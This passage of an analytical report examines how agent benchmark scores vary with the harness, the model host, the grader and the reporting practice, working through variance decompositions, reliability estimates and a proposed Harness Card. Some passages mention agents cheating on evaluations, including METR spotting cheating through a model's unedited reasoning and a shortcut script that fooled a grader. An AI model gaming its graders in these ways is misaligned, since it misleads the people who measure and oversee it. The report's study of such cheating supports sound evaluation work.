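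Evaluators must also state what the rule disallows and how they will look for violations. Saving an answer to avoid recalculating it is normal programming in many settings, so the instructions for the SHA-256 task would have to forbid it. Evaluators also have to check every model equally thoroughly. METR had access to Sol's unedited reasoning, which may have made some cheating easier to spot than it would be in a model whose reasoning is hidden. If evaluators closely inspect only one model's runs, that model may score lower simply because they caught it cheating more often.

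Dan and colleagues avoid some of these judgements by relying on results from fresh containers. If a solution passes in the agent's container but fails in a fresh one, or the reverse, they grade it twice more in fresh containers and take the majority of the three results from fresh containers. They therefore don't have to work out whether the agent meant to deceive the grader or was only trying to get past a missing library.

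## How much of the variation in scores comes from the harness

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance in scores as changing the model. In data from Shi and colleagues, by contrast, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. Both results can be right, because each depends on which models and harnesses the researchers compared. Even a modest difference between harnesses will look important if three models are almost equally strong, while most harnesses will seem to matter little if the models range from the strongest available to the cheapest.

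### Splitting a score into parts

If every model in a comparison runs in every harness, the score of model m in harness h splits into five parts:

B(m, h) = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε.

The grand mean μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect αₘ is the model's average score minus μ, and the harness effect βₕ is the harness's average score minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is what the pairing of model and harness adds to or subtracts from the sum of those three terms, and ε is run-to-run error. With only one score per pairing, no calculation on the grid can separate γ from ε.

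For example, the grand mean in WildClawBench's grid of four models and four harnesses is 41.1%. MiMo V2 Pro averages 2.7 points below it and Hermes Agent 4.5 points above it, so adding the two effects to the mean predicts a score of 42.9%. MiMo scored 48.1% in Hermes, and the 5.2-point difference is error and interaction between the model and the harness.

Zhang and colleagues summarise a grid with two variances:

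HV(m) = variance of B(m, h) over the harnesses, for one model

MV(h) = variance of B(m, h) over the models, for one harness

In the WildClawBench grid, HV is 45 squared points for MiMo V2 Pro but only 4 for MiniMax M2.7, whose scores hardly changed. MV ranges from 26 in Hermes to 78 in Codex. There is therefore no single harness variance or model variance, and Zhang and colleagues compare the averages. These averages overlap:

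average HV = Var(β) + Var(γ + ε)

average MV = Var(α) + Var(γ + ε)

The interaction between model and harness counts towards both, and so does error. An average MV above zero could come entirely from models suiting different harnesses, or from chance, so it doesn't show that some models are better overall. Shares of the total variation avoid this overlap by counting the interaction once, separately.

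### One strong model in WildClawBench

Ding and colleagues don't report such shares, but anyone can calculate them from their 16 published scores. The squared distances of the scores from the grand mean add up to 1,003. Model effects account for 639 of this, harness effects for 217, and interaction and error for 147. The table shows these as percentages, first for all 16 scores and then with some left out. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

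| Scores included | Model | Harness | Interaction and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models, all four harnesses | 64% | 22% | 15% |
| Without GPT 5.4 | 14% | 68% | 18% |
| Without Claude Code | 76% | 7% | 17% |
| Without GPT 5.4 or Claude Code | 42% | 41% | 18% |

Leaving out GPT 5.4 reverses the conclusion. It averages 51.6% across the harnesses, while the other three models average between 34.7% and 39.7%, and this gap accounts for most of the variation attributed to the model. Leaving out any one of the other three instead keeps the model's share of the variation between 55% and 76%.

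The harness's share similarly depends on including Claude Code, the harness with which all four models did worst. Without it, the harness accounts for only 7% of the variation in scores. If Ding and colleagues had left out the outlier model and the outlier harness, leaving three of each, they would have found that the model and the harness matter equally.

Most of the variation in the last column probably comes from interaction between model and harness rather than from run-to-run noise. In repeated runs of four models in OpenClaw, the average variance was about 1.5 squared points. If the other harnesses are about as noisy, noise would explain less than a tenth of the variance that remains after the model and harness effects.

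### The case for the harness

Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard: Kimi K2.6 (45.4), GLM-5.1 (45.3) and GPT-5.4 (44.6). They ran each model twice in each of three harnesses, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 steps. These tasks are long more for an agent than for an engineer, since the benchmark's difficulty labels indicate that 91 of them would take a person an hour or less.

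They built the harnesses as three levels of support:

- H1, the minimal harness, keeps the whole history in order, shows every tool with a long description, passes on raw error messages and doesn't retry failed tool calls.
- H2 summarises older steps and retrieves the relevant ones, shows only the tools the task needs, explains errors in a fixed format and retries temporary failures up to three times.
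- H3 adds a self-check after every step, a detector for repeated actions and contradictions, full checks of the output, and a way to return to an earlier state.

The scores are averages of the two runs, in per cent.

| Model | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Moving from H1 to H3 raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5 points each. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were at most 5 points apart. The average HV is 18.48 squared points and the average MV is 2.37, which gives the ratio of 7.8.

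The run records suggest why the harness helped. In H1, the agent often found a plausible fix but then used up its steps, lost track of what it had learned, or broke something that had worked. H2 kept the agent's work narrower and its changes smaller. H3's checks caught failed edits and test commands that ran no tests, which agents in H2 sometimes took as signs of success.

The harness made a larger difference on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public set of agent results across nine benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues quote its scores for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, in two harnesses, SWE-Agent and HAL Generalist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with HAL Generalist, and GPT-5 with medium reasoning scored 46% and 12%. Both gaps are 34 points, or 17 of the 50 tasks, which is far more than variation between reruns would explain. For o4-mini,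 the gap was nearly 48 points.

Other comparisons found smaller gaps between harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in a harness from its developer, xAI. Like the tool changes that Zhang and colleagues collected, these examples show how much a harness can change a score, but not how much it typically does.

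### The case for the model

Shi and colleagues used a much larger set of runs, covering eight models and 54 benchmarks. Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in their scores. They removed this variance with a linear mixed model, a regression that gives each benchmark its own baseline, and then estimated an effect for each model and each harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the highest and lowest effects was 0.451 for models and 0.087 for harnesses.

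Shi and colleagues' 5.2 is a ratio of ranges, while Zhang and colleagues' 7.8 is a ratio of variances, which depend on squared distances, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the harness ranges average 10 points and the model ranges average 3.5, so the harness range is about 2.9 times the model range. The number of items compared also affects the range. Eight random draws from a normal distribution have, on average, a range about 1.4 times that of four draws, so comparing eight models with only four harnesses inflates Shi and colleagues' ratio, but not by enough to account for 5.2 by itself.

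*SWE-Bench Pro V2* compares three models in three harnesses. Dan and colleagues used this comparison to calculate what explains whether a single attempt succeeds.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which task it was | 31.7% |
| Which model | 2.65% |
| Which harness | 0.29% |
| Interaction of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Everything else, including run-to-run variation | 65.0% |

The harness accounts for only 0.29% of the variation in single attempts and the model for 2.65%, but even a share this small can matter, since one of the three models solved about 8 points fewer tasks than the others. The shares are small because a single attempt can only succeed or fail, and the result depends mostly on the task and on luck. Averaging over 642 tasks removes nearly all of the luck, and differences in task difficulty cancel out because all nine pairings attempted the same tasks. Of the remaining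 variation between the nine average scores, the model accounts for about 80%, the harness for 9%, and interaction and error for 11%.

The same harness effect is therefore 0.3% of one total and 9% of another. In points, a harness typically differs from the average harness by about 1.3, while a model typically differs from the average model by about 3.8. Most of the roughly 70-fold gap between Dan and colleagues' 0.3% and the 22% from WildClawBench comes from dividing by different totals, so it doesn't show that the harness mattered 70 times as much on WildClawBench.

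### Close models, distant models and weak harnesses

Applying the same arithmetic to each comparison's average scores removes the differences in units. The Harbor-Index rows use the number of tasks passed in two conditions, Terminus-2 and the one Shi and colleagues call "native".

| Comparison | Model | Harness | Interaction and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 3 close models in H1 to H3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |
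| WildClawBench, 4 models in 4 harnesses | 64% | 22% | 15% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 3 models in 3 harnesses | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Harbor-Index, 9 models in 2 conditions | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| Harbor-Index, only the 3 strongest models | 72% | 23% | 5% |

The order of the first four rows largely follows how far apart the models' scores are. Zhang and colleagues' models average within 2 points of each other, while on Harbor-Index GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of the tasks in its native harness and MiMo V2.5 Pro passed 2.4%. Keeping only the three strongest models on Harbor-Index raises the harness's share of the variation from 1% to 23%. Li and colleagues' three models also scored fairly far apart, and the model accounts for about 94% of the variation across Claude Code and OpenCode.

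Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose "comparable" models and limit their claim to them. They argue, fairly, that leaderboards matter most when the leading models are close, but this restriction makes the claim hard to refute. They say that a larger average MV than HV, on long tasks with comparable models, would count against it. WildClawBench's grid has an average MV of 49 and an average HV of 23, but a defender could reply that GPT 5.4 is too strong to count as comparable. Without GPT 5.4, HV is again larger, at 2.7 times MV. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test comparability independently of the harness.

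The choice of harnesses matters as much. H1 is a deliberately weak baseline that never retries a failed tool call, and few people would use it. Without H1, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 4.5, after correcting for having only two harnesses left. The harness still matters more than the model, but part of the 7.8 comes from how poorly H1 performed. The 34-point gaps on SWE-bench Verified Mini may also partly reflect a harness poorly suited to the task, since SWE-Agent was built for software repair and HAL Generalist was not.

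Shi and colleagues' design, by contrast, tends to understate the harness's share of the variation, because its models range widely in ability, down to GPT-5 nano, while its four harnesses are all maintained products that can complete most kinds of task. Each model also ran in only two of the four harnesses. Codex ran only GPT models, so the estimate of its effect can't separate how good Codex is from how well it suits GPT models.

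In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, scores were close to the ceiling, so the harness could make little difference. The model accounts for 80% of the variation, mostly because of Inkling, the weakest of the three models. Without Inkling, the model accounts for 33%, the harness for 17%, and interaction and error for the other half. The six remaining scores are within 2.1 points of each other, so these shares hardly matter.

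These shares don't show how much the harness matters for agents in general, because nobody has drawn a random sample of models or harnesses. They are more useful for deciding what a particular team should improve. Based on Zhang and colleagues' grid, a team that already uses one of the three best models with a bare-bones harness should probably improve the harness first. But a team running a small model in Codex would gain far more from a better model than from a better harness, according to Shi and colleagues' regression.

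### Sampling error and the six reversals

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often the order of two models reversed between two harnesses. This happened in six of nine comparisons (three pairs of models, each compared across three pairs of harnesses). They take this as confirmation that the interaction between model and harness is large enough to matter.

Three of the six reversals depend on a difference of half a point, which is one attempt out of the 200 that each model made in each harness. One depends on GLM-5.1's half-point lead over Kimi K2.6 in H1, and the other two depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in H2. In the first of the two runs, both pairs were tied, and there were only three reversals.

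Six is also the largest possible number of reversals. Two models can be in only two orders, so at least two of the three harnesses must produce the same order unless there are ties. If the three models were equally good and each harness put them in a random order, an average of 4.5 of the nine comparisons would be reversals, and there would be six reversals 47% of the time. Six reversals is therefore about what one would expect from equally good models.

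How much these scores vary by chance depends on what is repeated. They seem to vary very little when the same tasks are run again. In all nine pairings, the two runs' scores differed by at most one task. That implies a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference between two models, so gaps of 2 points or more would then be real, at least on these 100 tasks. The agreement is surprisingly close, though. If just ten of the tasks had been a coin toss for each model, the chance of all nine pairs of runs agreeing this well would be about 1 in 500. Either very few tasks were borderline, or the two runs were less independent than fresh attempts usually are.

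If someone draws a new set of 100 tasks, there is much more room for chance. Suppose two models get different results on a share d of n tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then roughly

√(d / n).

With d = 15% and n = 100, this is 3.9 points. Running the same tasks again barely reduces it if the results are the same. No two models were more than 5 points apart in any harness, so none of the gaps between them would be convincing evidence of how the models compare on other tasks.

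This also affects the ratio of 7.8. If each pair of models disagreed on only 7 of the 100 tasks, the choice of tasks alone would give three equally good models an average MV of about 2.3. The measured value was 2.37, so the ratio's denominator may be mostly sampling error. If it is, we can learn little from the 7.8 about how much these models really differ. The evidence for an effect of the harness is stronger. All three models improved both from H1 to H2 and from H2 to H3, with an average total gain of 10 points.

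Zhang and colleagues recommend a further statistic, partial eta squared, for judging whether an interaction is real:

η²ₚ = SS(interaction) / [SS(interaction) + SS(error)],

where SS is a sum of squares. From the scores of their two separate runs, it comes to about 0.92 out of 1. This sounds decisive, but the error term contains only the differences between the two runs, not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. A benchmark with few tasks and steady reruns will get a high value even if the interaction would look quite different on the next hundred tasks.

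### How far a ranking survives a change of harness

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) ask in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* how reliably a benchmark ranks whatever its users want to compare. They analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from Harbor-Index. Their method, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing, where a pupil's mark depends partly on which questions the exam contains and who marks it. They treat models as the pupils and harnesses as the examiners.

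For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with nᵢ tasks and nₐ harnesses, reliability is

σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(IM)/nᵢ + σ²(MA)/nₐ + σ²(e)/(nᵢnₐ)].

σ²(M) is the variance of lasting differences between models. σ²(IM) is the interaction between models and tasks, σ²(MA) the interaction between models and harnesses, and σ²(e) everything left over. The result is near 1 if the ranking would hold up under new tasks and new harnesses, and near 0 if it would not. The harness effect β doesn't appear at all, because a harness that adds ten points to every model leaves the ranking as it was.

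More tasks shrink only the terms divided by nᵢ. With unlimited tasks, reliability can rise no higher than

σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MA)/nₐ].

If the interaction between model and harness contributes as much variance as the differences between models that hold across harnesses, testing with one harness limits reliability to 0.50, however many tasks the benchmark has. Using two harnesses raises the limit to 0.67, and using four raises it to 0.80.

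Hardy and colleagues estimate that the reliability of current model rankings is between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark. They estimate that adding unlimited tasks to existing benchmarks, without adding harnesses, would raise it by at most about 0.10. In the same data, rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed harness, have a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. System rankings are more reliable because how well a model works with its harness is part of what a buyer of the system wants to know, but is a source of error when comparing the models themselves.

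They also estimate inter-scaffold reliability, their term for how similarly two randomly drawn harnesses would rank the same models on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks. A rougher version of the calculation, using the plain scores, gives 0.75 for WildClawBench's four models, 0.27 without GPT 5.4, and zero for Zhang and colleagues' three closely matched models. So this measure also depends heavily on which models are compared.

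Some of these estimates rest on little data. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, the leaderboard has 13 models and two harnesses but only 14 pairings, so just one model ran in both. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, 24 models make 26 pairings, so two did. (Zhang and colleagues report gaps between harnesses for three models on this benchmark, possibly because the two papers used different snapshots of the leaderboard or counted a model's reasoning settings differently.) One or two models are too few to show how changing the harness affects a ranking of 24. Where comparisons are missing, the analysis relies on assumptions about the likely size of the effects, which Hardy and colleagues warn are no substitute for the comparisons.

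The advice on where to spend money depends less on any single benchmark. For ranking models on agent tasks in general, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's advantage on one particular benchmark then counts for less. This projection comes from the fitted model, not a new experiment, and assumes that an extra benchmark costs nothing to set up. Adding benchmarks also doesn't reduce the part of the model-harness interaction that is the same across all benchmarks, which only running more harnesses does.

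### When a harness can change the order of two models

If models P and Q run in the same harness h, the difference between their scores is

B(P, h) − B(Q, h) = (α_P − α_Q) + (γ_Ph − γ_Qh) + error.

The harness effect β cancels when two models are compared on the same harness, so its size doesn't affect the gap between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each scored 34 points lower with HAL Generalist than with SWE-Agent, one of the largest harness effects on record, but Sonnet led by 22 points with both.

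Two models change order between harnesses only if the interaction between model and harness is larger than the lead. In WildClawBench's grid, interaction and error together typically shift each score by about 4 points. The change in one model's lead over another between two harnesses depends on four scores, so it is typically about 8 points. GPT 5.4 averages 12 to 17 points more than the other models and ranked first with every harness. The other three models' averages are within about 5 points of each other, and all 10 reversals in the grid's 36 comparisons were among those three.

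Even those 10 reversals are less certain than the changes in the size of the leads. In each, one of the two gaps is 2.1 points or less, which a rerun could erase. MiMo V2 Pro trailed MiniMax M2.7 by 2.1 points in Claude Code and led it by 11.0 in Hermes. MiMo may well be no worse than MiniMax in either harness, but the size of its lead clearly depends on the harness.

The reversal that Zhang and colleagues report on SWE-bench Pro doesn't show an interaction between model and harness. They report that adding the search assistant WarpGrep reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and that it added 2.1 to 2.2 points to each score. If both models had WarpGrep, their gains differed by at most about 0.1 points, which is less than one of the benchmark's 731 tasks, so they were practically tied to begin with. The other possibility is that only one of the models had WarpGrep when their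 order reversed.

Much larger interactions occur, especially when a harness suits one model badly. On the repaired CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 49 points when both ran in the CORE-Agent harness, but led by one task when each ran in its developer's own harness.

That last comparison uses a different harness for each model, so β no longer cancels. If P runs in harness 1 and Q in harness 2, the difference also includes β₁ − β₂, and the order can change even without any interaction. GPT-5 in SWE-Agent scores 46% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in HAL Generalist scores 34%, although Sonnet scores 22 points higher when both models use the same harness. The same can happen when someone compares scores that two companies obtained in different harnesses. A lead in such a comparison is safe only if it is larger than the harness difference and the interaction combined.

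## What a report should state

A report should state which harness each model ran in, because readers otherwise can't judge whether a model's lead is larger than the effect of the harness. According to Zhang and colleagues, people who publish agent scores rarely disclose the harness and almost never keep it constant across comparisons. A report should also state the time limit, the grader and the company running the model, since each can change a score by several points.

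### A complete version of the 62.2%

The sentence "Claude Opus 4.7 scores 62.2% on WildClawBench" gives only the model and the benchmark. A fuller statement would be:

> Claude Opus 4.7, reached through OpenRouter and running in OpenClaw, had an average score of 62.2%, including partial credit, on the 60 tasks in the May 2026 WildClawBench paper. Each run took place in a Docker container with a working shell and browser and access to the web, and had a time limit of 300 to 1,200 seconds, depending on the task. The scores came from fixed rules, checks of the environment and GPT 5.4 as judge.

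Someone repeating the test would also need to know the following.

| Part | Further details | Why they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Company running the model, reasoning effort | GPT 5.4 lost 7.6 points between medium and high effort |
| Harness | OpenClaw release and settings | A new release can change prompts, tools or context rules |
| Environment | Container version, dates of the runs | The search tasks use the live web |
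| Limits | Memory, processing power, length of one reply | Removing a tight memory limit added 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Grader | Judge release, rubric, rule for runs that cheat | The rule for cheating changed one METR estimate about 24-fold |
| Repeats | Number of runs behind the 62.2%, and their spread | Four other models had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.9 points |

No report can list everything that might affect a run, so a practical rule is to include a detail if a plausible change to it could move the score by as much as the difference under discussion. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT 5.5 by four points, so a report of that lead should give both models' reasoning settings. The settings would matter much less if one model scored 60% and the other 10%.

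A report should also state how much results vary between repeated runs. *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations*, a guide from the data company Snowflake, tests an agent for a fictional lender on 40 questions. Between identical runs, the average correctness of its answers could differ by up to 0.03, and the agent called different tools on 11 of the questions. New instructions changed the average by 0.024, so the average can't show whether they helped. Larger changes were also not visible in the average, since the instructions fixed four failures but broke document retrieval elsewhere. Publishing results for each task lets readers see these changes.

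### How the access route changes a score

A score can change with the route that requests take from the harness to the model, even if the model stays the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, described this route in a December 2025 newsletter post. The evaluator's software sends each request in a particular format to a company that hosts the model, often through an aggregator such as OpenRouter.

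The request format alone can change a score. OpenAI reports that its Responses format improves results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3% over ChatCompletions, the older format that most hosts accept. MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own format and ChatCompletions. Both companies were describing their own interfaces, so independent tests would be useful.

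Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, on several open models through different hosting companies. Every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers or cut replies off earlier than they advertised. Requests for GPT-OSS that went through OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock arrived without the correct reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts made more mistakes with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3.

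In its test, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted the answer as wrong if they still failed. It normally resolves such errors before publishing a score on its leaderboard, so the test probably exaggerates how much hosts affect those scores. An evaluator who doesn't check for these errors could still publish scores that include them.

Such errors add up over an agent's run. If each request has a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable error, 12% of runs with 26 requests will have at least one.

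Naming the host may not identify the model either. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same address. Aggregators can also serve differently compressed copies of a model under one name. Reporting the date of the run helps with the first problem, and fixing the provider in the aggregator's settings helps with the second.

Epoch AI describes both the harness and the host as the biggest influence on results in different parts of its post. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. But most of the host comparisons used short questions, so the post doesn't establish which matters more on long tasks.

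### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a Harness Card with every agent score. The table summarises the card's seven layers and gives their entries for H3, the harness with the most support in their experiment.

| Layer | What to disclose | Example from H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Isolation, file and network access, time and step limits, how the evaluation starts | Docker, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
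| Tools | Tool list and descriptions, selection rule, error format, errors to retry | Task-relevant tools, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, ordering, summaries, retrieval, lasting memory, caching | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, retrieval of five relevant items |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation, rollback | Three attempts with increasing waits, rollback by up to three checkpoints |
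| Observability | Logs, checkpoints, whether others can audit failures | Full logs, last ten checkpoints |
| Verification | Parsing, self-checks, tests, detection of anomalies, final check | Self-checks, full output validation, anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects, secrets, human approval | Mainly a list of permitted actions |

They intend the card as a checklist, not a standard design. They are too optimistic in expecting that a reader with two cards could work out whether a difference in scores came from the model, the harness or the interaction between them. In their own detailed specification, 15 settings differ between H1 and H2, including the context limit, which falls from 200,000 tokens to 32,000. The cards would show which settings might explain the gain, but finding the cause would take further experiments that change fewer settings at a time.

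The card's designers made network access a minimum field but left it out of both the example card and the longer specification. The omission matters because an agent with web access might copy one of the published solutions.

The observability layer matters because an incomplete log can make a harness fault look like a model fault. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？* (2026) gives an example from Google's tests of a plugin for coding agents. The agent was supposed to search documentation according to a skill's instructions. The harness loaded the skill and ran the search in the same turn, but passed the instructions to the model only in the next one. In a simple list of tool calls, the model would seem to have ignored instructions it hadn't yet received. Logs therefore need to record which calls ran in parallel and what the model had received by each turn.

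The card's main omission is the grader. Its verification layer covers checks during the run, and the field closest to grading is the "evaluation entry point". It has no field for the judge, the rubric, the treatment of cheating or the number of repeats. This matters less in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which used SWE-bench's tests and published both runs, but a card for WildClawBench would not show that GPT 5.4 is the judge.

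A report should also specify what the judge reads. Google's judge at first received only the agent's final message, and in a test with 11 prompts it failed three runs that had met the criteria. If an agent checked a command's syntax before running it but didn't mention the check, the judge could not detect it. Snowflake's software gives each metric a version number that fixes the judge model, its prompt and its rubric, so a report can identify all three with that number if readers can look it up.

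The Harness Card also has no fields for the model's host, reasoning effort or maximum reply length. Zhang and colleagues put some of these details in a separate table. They used each developer's official service and limited replies to 4,096 tokens. A complete report therefore needs the Harness Card, a similar card for the grader, and a short record of how the evaluator accessed the model.

### Four ways to compare models

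Besides disclosing what they did, evaluators have to choose a comparison that fits their question. Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. In a locked-harness comparison, every model runs in one stated harness. In a factorial comparison, several models each run in several harnesses. Evaluators can also report each model's score in its best harness, or publish two separate tracks, as ARC Prize does.

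| Protocol | Question it answers | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Locked harness | Which model does best in this harness? | Choose or tune the harness to suit one model |
| Factorial | How much do the model, the harness and their pairing matter? | Include a very weak harness or an unusually strong model |
| Best harness for each model | How well can each model perform with suitable support? | Try more harnesses for a favoured model |
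| Two published tracks | How do models compare under shared rules, and how well do they perform with their developers' features? | Compare one model's score on the easier track with a rival's on the harder one |

WildClawBench's grid of four models and four harnesses shows how the choice affects the results. All scores are percentages.

| Model | OpenClaw only | Average of four harnesses | Best of four harnesses |
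|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 50.3 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| GLM 5 | 42.6 | 39.7 | 46.4 |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 40.2 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8 | 34.7 | 37.1 |

GPT 5.4 comes first in every column. GLM 5 leads MiMo by 2.4 points in OpenClaw and trails it by 1.7 when each uses its best harness. Both differences are small enough that a rerun might change them, so neither is good evidence that one model is better than the other.

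A locked harness can unintentionally favour one model. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from LangChain, a company that makes agent software, in which a second model scored lower in a harness tuned around the first. Reports should name the models that engineers used while developing the harness.

The smallest factorial comparison has two models and two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues require the same task order, execution environment, grading script, API settings and stopping rules throughout. The harnesses must also differ in a way that researchers expect to affect reliability, which leaves researchers a lot of room to choose a convenient pair. Each combination of model and harness needs at least two runs.

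*Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* (2026), from Runta, a company that sells tools to software developers, is a much larger example. Runta ran 22 coding harnesses with five models on 62 tasks, four times each, a total of 27,280 runs. The harness that gave the best value was different for each model, so someone who tested all 22 with one model and then bought the winner for another could easily choose badly.

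Reporting only each model's score with its best harness also tends to overstate the score, because the highest result is partly luck. Suppose four harnesses are equally good for a model, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the four scores will overstate the model's true score by about 1.5 points on average. With 22 harnesses, the overstatement is about 2.9 points. Evaluators can avoid this by using one set of runs to choose the harness and a new set to measure the score. They should also try the same number of harnesses for every model.

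If engineers have tuned the harness to a set of tasks, new runs on those tasks won't help, and the final measurement needs tasks that nobody used during tuning. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model risks tuning it to the tasks in this way.

Publishing one track with a shared harness and another with the developers' own avoids having to choose between them, but readers can still confuse the two tracks, as they did with GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores. Labeling every quoted score with its track, including in charts and headlines, would make that mistake easier to notice.

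### The proposal for a common framework

Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to agree on one framework for comparing models across many benchmarks. It would standardize how the harness calls a model, records each run and reads tool calls, and it would use environments with fixed versions. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks, tools and subject-specific instructions. The framework would have version numbers, so maintainers could improve it without treating old and new scores as equivalent.

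They argue that benchmarks currently differ in ways that have little to do with what the benchmarks are meant to measure. BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling, gives the model about 200 words of instructions, which specify only an output format. The general-purpose harness smolagents uses about 2,000 words, including worked examples and a planning procedure. Harnesses also differ in how they treat small mistakes. A strict parser rejects a tool call with a stray comma, while a lenient one runs it.

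Using the same parser for every model would remove this difference between evaluations, but it wouldn't affect all models equally. A strict parser mostly penalises models that have to write tool calls as ordinary text, because other models send them through a built-in interface that produces structured output. This is one reason to think that any fixed harness will favour some models.

The choice of harness can greatly change how models compare. On the repaired CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 49 points below Claude Opus 4.6 when both ran in CORE-Agent, but the gap disappeared when each model ran in its developer's harness. If CORE-Agent had been the common standard, every evaluator would have reported the 49-point gap.

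Zhu and colleagues compare their framework to a wind tunnel, where engineers can test two wing shapes under the same conditions without reproducing a real flight. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train a model in one particular harness, and a wing doesn't adapt to a tunnel in that way. Their comparison with graphics cards has a similar weakness. They describe testing every card on the same platform with the same driver version, but each manufacturer's cards generally need that manufacturer's driver, which is rather like a native harness.

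Despite these problems, a common framework would still be useful because it would remove many accidental differences and make progress easier to follow over time. Kapoor and colleagues showed that this is feasible on a small scale by running one general-purpose harness on three of their nine benchmarks. But a narrow lead under the common framework should be checked in a second, quite different harness before anyone attributes it to the models. Zhu and colleagues limit their proposal to comparisons between models, so product developers could still build whatever harness they like.

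### What evaluators and developers publish now

When Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they looked for earlier results on its nine benchmarks. They found only two on which four or more of their models had been run in the same harness. Two out of seven may be a fairer count, because their own leaderboard is the official one for two of the nine. Either way, the published scores didn't allow a controlled comparison of four models on most of these benchmarks.

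A named harness can also be faulty. Kapoor and colleagues found that one harness for τ-bench had leaked data to the agent, which invalidated the results. They discovered the leak only by inspecting the logs, after paying for many runs, and removed that harness from their analysis. Readers who had only the harness's name could not have found the leak.

Developers sometimes test on only part of a benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of difficulties with its infrastructure. For a given number of passes on those 477, a model's score on the full set could vary by 4.6 points, depending on how it would have done on the other 23. Readers can calculate this range because the number of problems run is public.

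Leading developers now release summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text, according to Chen, Rabanser and colleagues in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (2026). This gives outside evaluators less evidence about whether an agent solved a task honestly. Chen and colleagues urge leaderboards to adopt good reporting practices and to explain the rising cost of evaluation to the public.

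In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide Hugging Face published in November 2026, Ghosh and colleagues argue that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to check or build on. A Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), describes a table in the guide that has separate entries for the task, environment, grader, run records and results, and shows what to publish and what to protect.

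A report could also give evidence that the grader rejects at least one obvious shortcut, as the guide's worked example suggests. In that example, the agent has to fit curves to measurements of light scattered by graphene and calculate how defective the material is. Ghosh and colleagues wrote a script that skipped the fitting and read off the heights of the peaks. It still got the expected defect ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The researchers added a check of the fitted values for each peak.

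Hugging Face is building a common place for results, and its site has built-in support for results from selected benchmarks. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes running six open models on a benchmark of engineering problems, with all the containers and run records on the company's servers. Shared storage makes results easier to find and compare, but only if people upload the harness, limits and grader versions along with the score.

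### Low scores and safety thresholds

Apart from noise and grading errors, a model's score in one harness is a lower limit on the best score it could reach in any harness. A high score is therefore evidence that the model can do the tasks with that harness, while a low score is evidence only that this configuration didn't do them.

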